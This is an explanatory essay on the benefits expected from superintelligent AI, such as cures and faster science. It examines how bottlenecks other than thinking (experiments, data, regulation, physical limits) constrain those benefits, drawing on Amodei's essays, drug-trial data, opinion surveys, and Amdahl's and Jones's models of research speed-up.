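# The expected benefits of superintelligent AI, and what besides intelligence limits them

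## What is superintelligent AI, and what is a bottleneck that thinking cannot remove?

Superintelligent AI is AI that far exceeds the best humans at virtually all cognitive work, such as proving theorems, writing software, designing molecules or planning a business. Advocates expect it to cure most diseases, end extreme poverty and make science move many times faster. Nearly all of these goals also require steps other than thinking, such as growing cells, building factories, recruiting patients and granting licences. Greater intelligence does not automatically make these steps faster. The size of the benefits and when they arrive therefore depend on how long these steps take as well as on what AI can work out.

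### Superintelligent AI and powerful AI

Researchers differ on how capable an AI must be to count as superintelligent. The *AI Futures Model* (2025), from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, requires it to exceed the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks, by twice the gap between the best humans and the median professional. If the median professional scored 50 on some scale and the best human 70, superintelligent AI would need to score 110.

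*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), by a group based mostly at Google DeepMind, instead compares AI with whole organisations. It defines a superintelligent system as one that reliably outperforms tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts working on a single problem for ten years with the technology of 2010, and does so in a tenth of the time or less. The definition limits the experts to 2010 technology because better tools make people more capable, and people with good enough tools could build a superintelligent AI and give it the problem.

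Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, works with a threshold that he calls "powerful AI". He set it out in October 2024 in *Machines of Loving Grace*, an essay on what AI might do for human welfare. Powerful AI has these properties:

- It is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, including biology, programming, mathematics, engineering and writing.
- It can use every channel open to a person who works remotely, from text and video to keyboard control and the internet, and can order materials or direct an experiment that way.
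- It can take on a task that lasts hours, days or weeks and complete it alone, asking for clarification where a good employee would.
- It has no body, but it can operate existing tools, robots and laboratory equipment through a computer.
- The computers that trained it can run millions of copies, each of which takes in information and acts at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed.
- The copies can work on unrelated tasks or join forces, as human colleagues do.

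Amodei summarizes his definition as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". He repeated the definition word for word in *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026). In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), he wrote that such AI is likely to arrive if capabilities keep rising with computing power for another year or two.

The two terms differ mainly in how good a single copy has to be. One copy of powerful AI has to be only slightly better than the best humans, whereas superintelligent AI has to be far better than them. Much of powerful AI's advantage comes from its speed and the number of copies. Genewein and colleagues place a system that matches human experts across a broad set of tasks, without exceeding them, between human-level AI and superintelligence as they define it. The AI Futures Project likewise has a separate milestone for AI that is at least as good as top experts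 at virtually everything.

The boundary is less sharp than these definitions suggest. An entry on the EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement, distinguishes quality, speed and collective superintelligence, so a system could qualify by thinking better, thinking faster or consisting of many minds that work together. Genewein and colleagues also count millions of copies of an AI as one system, so a well-organised population of powerful AIs might pass their test even if no single member could.

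### Planes, pilots and the returns to intelligence

Economists call the inputs to production, such as labour, land and capital, factors of production. A factor is limiting when its shortage determines how much is produced. Amodei's example is an air force, which needs both planes and pilots. Suppose it has 100 planes and 60 pilots. Each new pilot puts another plane in the air, up to the 100th, but the 101st has no plane to fly. A factor's marginal return is the extra output from one more unit of it, with all other factors held fixed. For pilots, it falls from one plane to none after the 100th. Making the 101st pilot more skilled would not help, because planes and pilots are complements, which means a surplus of one cannot make up for a shortage of the other.

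Amodei proposes treating intelligence the same way. The marginal returns to intelligence are the additional results people get when intelligence rises and every other input stays the same. These returns differ greatly between tasks. A mathematical proof needs little besides thought and computing time, so better thinking helps a lot. A vaccine trial also needs volunteers, clinics and months of waiting, so the same improvement in thinking may help very little. The returns also depend on the period considered, so Amodei asks how much being smarter helps with each task and on what timescale. The closest economic research he knows of is on general purpose technologies and the investments firms must make alongside them.

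A non-cognitive bottleneck is an input other than thinking whose scarcity limits how fast a project can proceed. It may be time, data, materials, buildings, volunteers or permission.

### Five limiting factors

Amodei lists five factors that limit intelligence or complement it, and he presents the list as a guess.

The first bottleneck is the speed of the outside world. Cells and animals grow at their own rate, so a laboratory may wait days or weeks for a culture, months for an animal experiment and years for a study in humans. Many experiments also have to follow one another, because researchers need the result of one to design the next. Extra workers do not shorten this serial time. A million copies of an AI could plan a million separate experiments at once, but they could not start the tenth step of a chain before the ninth had finished. Amodei concludes that a large project, such as developing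 a cure for cancer, may have a minimum duration that more intelligence cannot reduce.

A shortage of data can stop even very good thinkers. Particle physicists have produced a wide range of theories, but their accelerators supply too little data to choose between them. Amodei doubts that superintelligent physicists would do drastically better, unless they sped up the construction of a bigger accelerator. In biology, he thinks poor data quality is a bigger problem than a shortage of data. For instance, measuring the proteins in a sample may not show which cells they came from.

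Intrinsic complexity is a different obstacle, since it can remain even when the data are good. Amodei's example is the three-body problem, the task of predicting how three objects move when each attracts the others by gravity. Such a system is generally chaotic, meaning that small errors grow exponentially. If δ is the error in the starting measurement, Δ is the largest acceptable error in the forecast, and d is the time in which the error doubles, the forecast stays useful for a time of d × log₂(Δ/δ). Huge gains in precision or computing power therefore extend the forecast only a little. If the error doubles every day, a measurement one thousand times more accurate adds about ten days, and one a million times more accurate adds about twenty.

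Constraints from humans include laws, habits and the behaviour of governments. For example, an AI that has designed an excellent drug still cannot lawfully skip the required clinical trials. Amodei assumes that an AI with acceptable aims would not break laws or harm people to move faster, so these constraints hold even where the AI could evade them. He considers many of them inefficient or actively harmful, and gives the example of nuclear power, which works but has had much less effect than it could have because of regulation or misplaced fears.

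Physical laws are the last bottleneck and the only absolute one. For example, a computer must use a minimum amount of energy for every bit of information it erases, which limits how much computing fits into a given space.

Genewein and colleagues give a similar list. They list the manipulation of matter separately, because building things takes time, energy and materials even when the design is perfect. They also add limits from logic and computer science, such as the proof that no program can determine, for every possible program, whether it will ever stop. They caution that such general limits do not easily settle whether a superintelligent AI could achieve a particular goal, such as a cure for ageing. Many of the limits on computation, for instance, concern the worst case, and approximate solutions often do well in practice. It is also much harder to know how close current medicine or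 engineering is to a limit than to know that the limit exists.

### How a drug reaches patients

A new drug begins with a target, a molecule such as a protein or a stretch of DNA that plays an important role in a disease. Researchers spend about six years looking for a compound that acts on the target, according to The Scientist's *Understanding the Drug Development Process*, and then two to three years testing it in the laboratory and in animals. In the United States, the developer must file the animal and toxicity data with the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before human trials begin. Phase I checks safety and dose, usually in up to 100 healthy volunteers, and Phase II looks for a first sign of benefit in 100 to 500 patients, by the figures in *What is the impact of patient recruitment on offshoring of clinical trials?* Phase III seeks to confirm the benefit in 300 to 3,000 people,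 enough to reveal side effects that smaller trials miss, according to the FDA's *Step 3*. The regulator then reviews the evidence and decides whether to approve the drug. For 2011 to 2020, *Valuation of Medical Innovation in Orphan Diseases* gives 2.3 years for Phase I, 3.6 for Phase II, 3.3 for Phase III and 1.3 for the review, or about 10.5 years in all. IQVIA's *Accelerating Drug Development from First in Human to Approval* (2026) puts the median duration of clinical development at 10 years in 2025.

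Other estimates are shorter. The Scientist gives four to seven years for the three phases, and Amodei gives seven to eight years as the typical time in the regulatory pipeline. The estimate from IQVIA, a company that runs trials for drug makers, includes the waits between trials, which grew by three months according to the IQVIA Institute's *Global R&D Trends 2026* (2026).

Several of the limiting factors slow this chain. Patients' bodies take time to respond to treatment, researchers lack data on a drug's effects in humans until humans have taken it, and the law requires evidence before approval. But some of the ten years is simply delay. *Clinical Trials Day and the Changing Equation of R&D Success* (2026), an article by an IQVIA executive in Applied Clinical Trials, attributes the gaps between trials to late decisions and poor preparation, which better planning could improve. Enrolment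 looks harder to speed up by thinking alone. It took 16.3 months in 2025, up from 14.9 the year before, and it depends on how much work clinics can take on and whether patients agree to join.

### The short run and the long run

A factor that severely limits AI's benefits this year may matter less in ten years. Amodei therefore separates the short run, in which AI has to work with existing laboratories, instruments and rules, from the long run, in which AI can help to change them. Researchers might find a way to learn from cells in a dish what they now learn from experiments on live animals. Engineers might build the accelerator that supplies the missing data. Governments might improve the trial system, or new jurisdictions might run trials with less bureaucracy. In his 2026 essay on policy, Amodei adds that AI could spare developers the tests in several animal species by predicting whether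 a compound is toxic, provided that regulators agree on what proof they would accept.

So other factors would at first limit intelligence everywhere. AI would then find ways around more and more of them, though never around physical law. Each workaround would take time. Before a regulator drops an animal test, for example, someone has to show that the replacement predicts harm at least as well, which also requires experiments. The benefits depend on the order in which these limits are overcome and how long each one takes.

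Amodei also applies this reasoning to AI that builds better AI. He expects this to happen but thinks it will matter less than people imagine, because factors other than intelligence will by then limit the speed of progress. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace* disagrees, and asks how anyone could be confident that there is no way to speed up or get around most of these bottlenecks. Amodei does not claim that, and names several such ways himself. They disagree about how many more a far smarter AI would find, which we cannot determine from a list of today's obstacles.

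Amodei's framework leads him to reject two extreme positions. The first is that powerful AI would transform the world within seconds or days by improving itself and solving every scientific and practical problem. He replies that even a country of geniuses would have to build hardware and wait for biological experiments. The second is that data and social obstacles already limit progress so much that smarter-than-human intelligence would add very little. He credits the economist Tyler Cowen and the journalist Matt Yglesias with raising this as a serious concern, though he doubts that either fully believes it.

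Against that view, he says he can think of hundreds of problems on which a large group of very smart people would drastically speed up progress, especially if they could act in the world as well as analyse it. In biology, he imagines an AI that designs experiments, directs the people or robots who carry them out, and invents new methods of measurement. This is an expert's judgement, and he offers no measurement to support it. He guesses that major discoveries in biology would come at least ten times faster, which falls between the extremes, and he expects the speed-up to differ by field.

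## Which benefits are expected, and what should count as one?

Amodei's 2024 essay gives the most detailed list of benefits expected from advanced AI. He assumes that powerful AI arrives and its risks do not materialize, then guesses what people could achieve in the following five to ten years. Google DeepMind's CEO Demis Hassabis, OpenAI's CEO Sam Altman, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom have described futures at least as ambitious.

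### Amodei's forecast

Amodei covers five areas: physical health, mental health, economic development, peace and governance, and work and meaning. His central prediction is that AI will bring about in 5 to 10 years the progress in biology and medicine that human biologists would have made in 50 to 100. He calls this the "compressed 21st century".

Amodei bases this prediction on his view that a very small number of discoveries, perhaps one a year, drive more than half of all progress in biology. Most of them give researchers a new way to measure or alter living things, as the gene-editing tool CRISPR did. He believes more talent would produce such discoveries faster, because the same few people often make several, which suggests that skill matters more than luck. Many could also have been made earlier. For example, biologists had known about CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s, but took another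 25 years to realise it could edit genes. He is open to the idea of 1,000 years of progress in 5 to 10 years, but very sceptical of 100 years of progress in one year, because some experiments have to be done in sequence.

His list for physical health is as follows:

- Doctors can prevent or treat nearly all natural infectious diseases.
- Cancer cases and cancer deaths both fall by 95% or more, although some rare and difficult cancers may persist.
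- Embryo screening prevents most genetic disease, and a safer successor to CRISPR cures most of it in people already born.
- Doctors can prevent Alzheimer's disease, but may find it very hard to reverse existing damage.
- Treatments improve for most other conditions, including diabetes, obesity, heart disease and autoimmune disease.
- People gain control over their weight, appearance and reproduction.
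- The human lifespan doubles to about 150 years.

Amodei says he used no rigorous method and the details will almost certainly prove wrong. Simple arithmetic suggests that his cancer forecast is bolder than it looks. He notes that cancer death rates have fallen by about 2% a year for several decades. At that rate, they would fall by 64% in 50 years and 87% in 100, and a fall of 95% would take almost 150 years. His forecast therefore amounts to more than a century of progress at the present rate.

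The lifespan forecast also relies on a trend. Life expectancy rose from about 40 to about 75 years in the 20th century, so another doubling would match the last one. But the earlier gain came mostly from preventing early deaths, many of them in childhood, and Amodei accepts that the next one would require treatments that slow ageing. He points to drugs that extend the maximum lifespan of rats by 25 to 50%, and to turtles that live for 200 years. These examples make a longer human life more plausible, but they are weak evidence that researchers could achieve it within ten years. He thinks the most important missing tool may be a reliable biological marker of ageing, because without one a trial might have to run for decades.

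He expects the same speed-up in mental health. He guesses that most mental illness, including depression, schizophrenia and addiction, can probably be cured, and that everyday problems such as poor concentration or a quick temper can be solved too. Conditions that involve the structure of the brain, such as psychopathy, may be harder to cure.

He is less confident about goals that depend more on governments and institutions. He is optimistic that perhaps half of AI's health benefits could reach even the poorest countries within 5 to 10 years, since health campaigns have already eradicated smallpox and nearly eradicated polio. He is hopeful but not confident about economic growth, and calls 20% annual growth in developing countries a dream scenario. He sees no strong reason to expect AI to advance peace and democracy, because both sides of a conflict can use it. He suggests that AI could make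 courts fairer and improve public services, but adds that these ideas may be "unrealistically utopian". This pattern follows from his view that intelligence achieves less where human choices are the limiting factor.

### What he and others have said since

In August 2026 Amodei wrote on X that it would be possible to cure most human disease in about 5 to 10 years (CBS News, *Anthropic is betting AI can help conquer disease and generate big bucks*). Mion (2026) reported the same prediction in September in *Anthropic CEO says AI could cure most major diseases within next decade*. In a November 10 video for investors in Anthropic's coming stock market listing, he went further, saying that cancer, Alzheimer's, heart disease and mental illness would be "relics of the past" in less than a decade (Financial Express, *Cancer, Alzheimer’s will be relics of the past*). At the listing he added that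 AI could strengthen democracies, boost economies and help lift people out of poverty (Mint, *As Anthropic IPO debuts, founders see AI accelerating medical breakthroughs, transforming lives*).

The predicted date has hardly changed since 2024. Amodei wrote then that the world might achieve his whole list in 7 to 12 years if AI advanced quickly, which means between 2031 and 2036. A decade from November 2026 also ends in 2036. However, the statement to investors is much less qualified. In 2024 he counted the years only from the arrival of powerful AI, expected some cancers to remain, and promised better treatment for heart disease, not its elimination. The prospectus for the listing is more cautious than the video and refers to "potentially" curing these diseases.

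Hassabis made a similar but more hedged claim in 2025, saying that AI might one day help to cure all disease, "maybe within the next decade or so" (quoted in Dattani and Trefethen's podcast, *Will AI solve medicine?*). He has also suggested that AI could shorten a decade of drug discovery to a few weeks, according to Financial Express. Even then, the drugs would still need human trials.

Altman's promises extend well beyond medicine. In *The Intelligence Age* (2024), he predicted that triumphs such as fixing the climate, founding a space colony and discovering all of physics would eventually become commonplace. In *The Gentle Singularity* (2025), he imagined that people might solve high-energy physics one year and begin to colonise space the next. He gave few details of how this would happen.

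In *Deep Utopia* (2024), Bostrom supposes, without giving a timetable, that superintelligent AI has arrived safely, that people govern it well, and that technology is close to its physical limits. He then asks what would give life meaning. Nobody would need to work for money, and much other effort would lose its practical purpose. A pill could replace exercise, for example. People could also reshape their own bodies and minds. His argument separates removing hardship from living a good life, since a society could achieve everything on Amodei's list and its members would still have to find out what they want to do.

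### Expectations inside and outside an AI company

In October 2026 Anthropic published a comparison of its employees' expectations with the American public's. NDTV's *AI Insiders Far More Bullish Than Public On Nobel-Level Discovery* reports that the polling company Morning Consult surveyed 10,980 US adults in August, and Anthropic polled 1,334 of its employees. Among the employees, 91% expected AI to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of the public. In a second public survey, conducted in September with 7,613 adults, 44% expected this.

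Anthropic's employees and the public broadly agree about what AI can do now but differ about how fast it will improve. About a quarter of each group believe that a current system can design, run and publish a scientific study as well as a qualified professional, according to TecnoAndroid's *Anthropic, il 91% dello staff vede un’IA da Nobel entro il 2030*. Nine in ten employees expect AI to carry out research on its own by 2027, compared with 38% of the public. Depending on the task, between 19% and 40% of the public think AI will never be able to do it, compared with at most 2% of employees.

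Anthropic's researchers also worked out the economic growth that people's answers implied. The median for 2030 was 5.4% among the public and 17.1% among employees, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 内部调查*. The US economy had grown by 2.2% in the previous year.

Employees often use models before their release, so they may have better evidence about the rate of improvement. They also work for a company whose value depends on high expectations. The survey cannot separate these explanations. Its headline question is also about a discovery, which is some way from a cure, while the public mainly hopes for cures. When Anthropic (2026) asked nearly 52,000 Americans for their top three hopes for AI, 48% chose curing diseases such as cancer or Alzheimer's. Economic progress was chosen by 23%, according to The Decoder's *Over half of Americans fear losing both their jobs*.

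### Capabilities, products and outcomes

Fidji Simo, an adviser to OpenAI, complained in August 2026 that people often draw a straight line from smarter models to cures, as quoted in The Indian Express' *Anthropic’s Dario Amodei defends AI warnings* (2026). Several steps lie between the two, and it helps to name them. A capability is something an AI can do, such as predicting the shape of a protein. A product is something people can use, such as an approved drug. An outcome is a change in people's lives, such as fewer deaths from a disease. A capability may never lead to a product, because most molecules that look promising fail in testing. A product may do little good if patients cannot afford it or do not trust it.

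A promise to end a disease is kept only when the disease ends. Even then, AI may have contributed little, so we should also ask whether the disease would have ended anyway. Amodei forecasts progress that human scientists would have made later, so much of the benefit he promises is getting it sooner. His own family's experience shows why this matters. His father died of hepatitis C only a few years before the arrival of drugs that cure about 95% of patients, according to Business Today.

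If a drug prevents D deaths a year and AI brings it forward by T years, AI has prevented about D × T deaths. For a drug that saves 100,000 lives a year, that is about 800,000 deaths if it arrives eight years early, but only about 50,000 if another team would have found it six months later. Improvements that were already under way should also be subtracted. If cancer death rates keep falling by 2% a year without any help from powerful AI, they will be 18% lower after a decade, so only a fall beyond that should count.

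Who receives a benefit also matters. Amodei notes that output per person is about $75,000 a year in the United States and about $2,000 in sub-Saharan Africa. He writes that it would be a terrible moral failure if AI enriched the United States and did little for sub-Saharan Africa. How widely a benefit spreads depends partly on the product's design. Doctors have to treat malaria each time a person catches it, whereas a single-dose vaccine would need only one visit. Amodei is somewhat reassured that people have generally used medical treatments once they exist.

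### Three cases

AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, has produced predictions for more than 200 million proteins, while laboratories had worked out fewer than 200,000 structures in about fifty years of experiments. Most of the predictions would not exist yet without AI, and researchers in any country can benefit because they are free to use. The predictions are a capability and a useful research product, but not yet an outcome for patients, because researchers cannot tell from a protein's shape whether blocking it will make anyone better. As NDTV Profit points out, AlphaFold's success does not mean that scientists can cure cancer or Alzheimer's within a decade.

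The capability itself is also worth checking. In a blog post that Dattani and Trefethen discuss, Claus Wilke recalls that papers in the 2000s made it seem that researchers had solved the design of new protein shapes by 2003 and of enzymes by 2008. Twenty years later, both are still active areas of research, and scientists studying a particular protein may find that no available method works well on it. Wilke's explanation is that researchers had chosen problems with plenty of data and a good chance of success.

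A proof in pure mathematics is different, because it is finished as soon as someone has checked it. AI has now proved theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades. Whether such a proof counts as a benefit depends on what we value. People who value understanding for its own sake gain something at once, though few of them can follow the argument, while people who care only about health or income may wait a very long time. Leonhard Euler proved a theorem about remainders in the 18th century, and in 1977 it became part of RSA, a method of encryption that later protected payments on the internet. Nobody has found a use for many other theorems. Nobody knows when a human would have found the proof either, so it is hard to estimate how much time AI saved.

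The Swedish mammography trial comes closest to a benefit for patients. Two radiologists normally read each mammogram in Swedish screening. Gommers and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned about 106,000 women to this standard method or to screening with AI (*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*). In the AI group, software gave each mammogram a risk score and marked suspicious areas. One radiologist then read most of the mammograms, and two read those with the highest scores.

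Radiologists who used AI detected 80.5% of cancers at screening, compared with 73.8% for the standard method, with no more false alarms. Interim results had also shown that radiologists had 44% fewer readings to do. But finding more cancers does not always help patients, because some tumours grow so slowly that they would never have caused harm. The researchers therefore counted interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening and before the next one is due. These tend to be more dangerous, so a fall in their number would suggest that AI was catching harmful tumours.

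The AI group had 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women, 12% lower than the 1.76 in the standard group, but the difference was not statistically significant. With so few cases, the results are compatible with anything from a fall of about 35% to a rise of about 18%. They support the claim that AI-supported screening is not much worse than the standard method on this measure, which the researchers designed the trial to test. They do not establish that it is better, and the trial did not measure deaths from breast cancer.

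Even so, this is the best evidence of the three, because the standard group shows what would have happened without AI. How widely the benefit would spread is less certain. The lighter workload might help a country with too few radiologists a lot, but only if it has mammography machines. The software is also a narrow tool, so its success is weak evidence of what superintelligent AI would do.

### How to measure the benefits

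OpenAI's *Reigniting the Discovery Engine for Tomorrow’s Cures* (2026) judges the life sciences by lives saved, suffering prevented and years gained. These measures can conflict. Counting deaths averted is simple, but it gives the same weight to saving a five-year-old and a 90-year-old. It also misses most of the harm from conditions such as depression, which cause far more years of ill health than years of life lost.

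Measuring benefits in years of healthy life deals with both problems. Health economists give each condition a weight between 0, for full health, and 1, for a state as bad as death. To calculate the healthy years lost, they multiply the weight by the years a person spends in that condition and add the years lost to early death. If depression has a weight of 0.4, a treatment that spares someone ten years of it gains four healthy years. Preventing the death of a child who would have lived another 70 years in good health gains 70. The weights are a matter of judgement. The scale also stops at full health, so it cannot measure the richer everyday experience that Amodei also hopes for.

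The usual measure of poverty is the number of people who live below a fixed line. This keeps attention on the poorest, whose incomes barely affect a global average. But the number falls when someone's income rises from just below the line to just above it, and doesn't change when someone's income doubles but stays below the line.

GDP, the market value of everything an economy produces, is the broadest measure and the one economists most often use to forecast the effects of AI. Epoch AI, a research group that has made such forecasts itself, criticizes this habit in *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026). It asks whether people would have spread to the stars or learned to upload their brains if AI raised world GDP a hundredfold. We could not work that out from GDP alone, or whether anyone had cured Alzheimer's, because many different mixtures of goods could add up to the same total.

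Epoch AI adds that growth in real GDP, which is adjusted for inflation, could slow down even while machines took over all work and output exploded in every ordinary sense. Part of the reason is that economists weight each product's growth by its share of spending. Suppose half of all spending goes on automated goods, whose output doubles every year, and half on other things, whose output grows by 1%. Measured growth is then about 50%. If automated goods later become so cheap that they take only 1% of spending, measured growth falls to about 2%, although their output is still doubling every year. Similarly, a cheap cure might add less to GDP than the years of treatment it replaced.

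Epoch AI proposes that forecasters pick one technology, define it exactly, state what they assume about the AI, and estimate how long the work would take. One precedent is Konstantin Tsiolkovsky's calculation in 1903 that liquid fuel could take a rocket into space, 41 years before one got there. Epoch AI admits that it chose successful examples, and that a list of failures might look much worse. The method would make a promise such as "cure Alzheimer's" easier to check, since someone would first have to decide whether it meant prevention, a halt to the decline or recovery. But it only estimates when a technology will arrive, and we would still need health statistics to learn whether patients were better off.

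### Are the promises marketing?

Critics say these forecasts help to sell shares. In *Anthropic's Dario Amodei Promises 'Age of Miracles'*, Kalinic reports that the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus compared Amodei's video for investors unfavourably with the claims of Elizabeth Holmes, whose blood-testing company collapsed in a fraud case. Rami Elghandour, a biotechnology executive, said it was insane to make such statements in a pitch to investors. Dave Ricks, chief executive of the drug company Eli Lilly, said the outcome would be amazing but was unlikely, because most of biology is still unknown and trials in people take a long time.

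Amodei has raised much of this objection himself. In 2024 he said that Anthropic rarely discussed AI's benefits partly because AI companies that do so can sound like propagandists, and that he thought it was "bad for your soul" to spend too much time promoting your own business. According to *Dario Amodei admits AI companies have not delivered on their promises* (Constantin, 2026), he wrote in August 2026 that the promise to cure cancer had become a cliché that most people found deceptive, and that only "actually curing cancer" would work. He said the most accurate criticism of AI companies, including his own, was that they had not yet delivered on their big promises. Three months later he told investors that four of the world's worst groups of diseases would soon be gone.

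A financial motive does not make a forecast false. Amodei published nearly the same prediction two years before the listing, and the poll of his staff suggests that people inside the company share his optimism, although many of them also have a stake in its success. The motive explains the missing qualifications better than it explains the forecast, and it is a good reason to judge the companies by outcomes.

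Even a cure for a disease might not make the public trust AI companies. Constantin reported that an OpenAI employee replied to Amodei that drug companies produce medical advances all the time and are still among the least trusted businesses. She expected the public to also judge AI companies by their prices, their lobbying and who shares in the gains.

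## How much faster does research go if only the thinking speeds up?

Suppose a research project takes ten years, and the researchers spend three of them thinking and seven building equipment, running experiments and waiting for results. If AI did the thinking ten times faster, the project would take 7.3 years. If AI did it instantly, the project would still take seven years. That is only about 1.4 times faster, far from the tenfold speed-up that Amodei guesses for biology. Whether he is right depends on how many of the other steps AI can take over, and on whether money or new tools can shorten the rest.

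### Amdahl's law

The computer engineer Gene Amdahl described this limit in 1967, for programs that run on many processors at once. Let p be the fraction of the work that the processors can share, and N the number of processors. The program then runs 1 / ((1 − p) + p/N) times as fast as on one processor. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) applies this formula to people who work with AI. As N grows, p/N approaches zero, and the speed-up approaches 1/(1 − p). In the ten-year project p is 0.3, so the limit is 1/0.7, or about 1.43. Infinitely fast thinking would make a ten-year project ten times faster only if thinking took up nine of the ten years.

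John Gustafson replied in 1988 that people with more processors often take on more work in the same time, rather than finishing the same work sooner. AI could expand research in the same way. With enough laboratories and staff, a country of geniuses could run a hundred seven-year projects at once. Each would still take seven years, but there would be a hundred times as many discoveries. This helps explain why Amodei is open to 1,000 years of progress in a decade but doubts that 100 years could fit into a single year.

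*The Novelty Bottleneck* accepts Gustafson's point only for routine problems. It argues that on a new kind of problem, extra AI agents have to wait for a person's judgement. That is a fair description of AI that needs supervision. Superintelligent AI would by definition have better judgement than the person, so it would not need to wait for theirs, but it would still have to wait for the results of experiments.

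### Jones's model

The economist Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, set out to put numbers on Amodei's idea of marginal returns to intelligence. He divides research into a large number of tasks, such as choosing a question, running an experiment and analysing the data. Let Z be whatever the research is meant to improve, such as survival with a heart condition. Z then improves at the rate

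dZ/dt = ζ × Z^φ × (∫ r(j)^θ dj)^(1/θ)

Here r(j) is the output of task j, and the integral runs over all tasks. The constant ζ sets the scale, and φ describes whether progress gets easier or harder as the field advances. The rate of progress depends on an average of what researchers achieve at each task.

The number θ measures how complementary the tasks are, and it determines what kind of average this is. If θ is 1, it is the ordinary average, and a surplus at one task makes up for a shortage at another. The lower θ is, the more the slowest tasks count. At −1 it is the harmonic mean (the reciprocal of the average of the reciprocals), which Amdahl's law also uses. Suppose two tasks each have an output of 1, and AI raises one output to a million. The ordinary average rises to about 500,000, but the harmonic mean stays just below 2.

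In the model, people can do every task and machines can do a share γ of them. "Machines" covers all research equipment, from computers to microscopes and particle accelerators. The output of a machine task is m(j) × x(j), the machine's productivity multiplied by the amount of machinery. The output of a human task is H × l(j), human productivity multiplied by the amount of labour. The team divides a fixed budget between machines and people to make progress as fast as possible. In official statistics, labour is about two-thirds of research spending, so Jones mostly takes the machine share, s, to be one-third.

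AI can then improve in two ways. Machines can become λ times better at their tasks, or they can take over tasks from people, who are left with a fraction ρ of what they do now. Together, these changes multiply the rate of progress by

[λ^(−b) × s × (1 − ρ(1 − γ))/γ + ρ(1 − s)]^(−1/b), where b = θ/(θ − 1)

If machines become infinitely good, the first term disappears. For θ = −1, the speed-up then has a simple ceiling of 1/[ρ(1 − s)]².

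In the first case, machines become infinitely good at the tasks they already do, and people keep all of theirs. Research can then go at most 1/(2/3)², or 2.25, times faster. This is the product of two equal gains. Machine tasks caused a third of the total delay, so removing that delay makes research 1.5 times faster, as in Amdahl's law. The team also no longer needs to spend a third of its budget on machines, so it can hire 1.5 times as many people for the remaining tasks.

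The second gain exists only if money can speed up the remaining tasks. Money can pay for more technicians to prepare samples, but it cannot make cells divide faster. For research that is mostly waiting, the answer is therefore closer to 1.5.

The ceiling of 2.25 is also generous because it assumes that all machines become infinitely productive. Much of the money goes on buildings, electricity and instruments, which smarter AI does not improve in that way. If AI does half of the machine tasks and the other half stay as they are, the ceiling falls to 1/(5/6)², or 1.44.

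Even a gain of that size would matter a great deal over time. Jones considers what would happen if productivity growth rose from its historical 1.8% a year to 2.6%, a 44% increase. After 150 years, people would be about 50 times richer, compared with about 15 times at the old rate.

### How much AI must take over for a tenfold speed-up

Much larger gains are possible once AI takes over tasks that people do now. With θ = −1 and a machine share of one-third, the ceiling is 2.25/ρ². That gives a ceiling of 4 if AI takes over 25% of human tasks (ρ = 0.75), 9 if it takes over 50%, and 225 if it takes over 90%.

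For a tenfold speed-up, 2.25/ρ² has to equal 10, so ρ is 0.47. AI must therefore take over about 53% of human research tasks, and at exactly that share it would have to be infinitely good at them. Jones calculates that machines would need to be about 100 times better than today's if AI does 60% of human tasks, but only about 10 times better if it does 80%. He concludes that powerful AI would not speed up a field tenfold if a computer cannot do at least half of what its researchers do.

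These figures again assume that every instrument is infinitely good. If half of the machine tasks stay as they are, the maximum speed-up at 90% automation drops from 225-fold to about 18-fold, and a tenfold speed-up requires AI to take over about 78% of human tasks. Ordinary laboratory equipment hardly affects the speed of research while people do most of the work, but it becomes the main constraint once they no longer do.

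The results also depend heavily on θ. The table gives the ceilings for three values of θ, assuming a machine share of one-third and infinitely good machines.

| θ | AI takes over no human tasks | 50% of them | 90% of them | Share needed for a tenfold speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 3.4 | 27 | 3,375 | 30% |
| −1 | 2.25 | 9 | 225 | 53% |
| −2 | 1.8 | 5.2 | 58 | 68% |

The answer therefore differs between fields. In pure mathematics nearly every task is cognitive, so AI could take over almost all of them, with hardly any limit on the speedup. Experiments make up a large share of the work in drug development, and Jones expects only modest acceleration in fields like this, even with superintelligent AI. He regards AlphaFold as an enormous improvement at one important task that has not by itself sped up the whole process much.

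He does not measure the share of tasks in either field, but he explains how to. PaperBench, a test from 2025, breaks the replication of 20 machine learning papers into 8,316 tasks that researchers can grade one by one. The best AI system at the time completed 21% of them. We would learn far more about the coming speed-up from a similar breakdown of drug development than from another test of how clever the models are.

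### The evidence for bottlenecks

The best estimate of θ comes from a study of scientific teams. Jones and Ahmadpoor (2019) compared citations to a team's work with citations to each member's work in general. The team's impact was typically near the harmonic average of its members' impact, which gives more weight to the less-cited members. If a star could make up for weaker colleagues, the team's impact would be near the ordinary average or above it. They estimated θ separately for hundreds of fields of science and invention, and found that it was negative in all of them and about −1 in the median field.

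However, they varied the people on a team, not the machines. A weak co-author may hold back a paper by making mistakes, while a slow experiment delays it, and there is no strong reason to expect the same θ for both. Researchers also tend to team up with people of similar impact, which leaves fewer mixed teams to learn from.

Jones therefore adds evidence from machines that already far outperform people at some tasks. A computer takes a minute to invert a large matrix that would take him a lifetime by hand, but economics has not sped up nearly as much. Telescopes and microscopes are vastly better than the human eye, but other limits on astronomy and biology remain. In particle physics, computers took over huge calculations, yet people still do a large share of the important tasks, partly because new tools create new work.

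These examples are good evidence against expecting too much from a machine that does one thing extremely well, but weaker evidence about superintelligent AI, which could also do much of the new work its tools create.

### From research to the whole economy

When research speeds up in only some fields, the economy as a whole speeds up less than those fields do. In the 1960s the economist William Baumol pointed out that sectors where productivity rises slowly can hold back overall growth. The Gradient's *Why transformative artificial intelligence is really, really hard to achieve* gives the example of an economy that produces only essays and buildings. If AI makes writing 100 times faster and does nothing for construction, the economy may only double in size, because essays cannot replace buildings. Similarly, as factories and farms became far more productive, televisions and food became relatively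 cheap, and people now spend more of their income on health care and education, which are harder to make more efficient.

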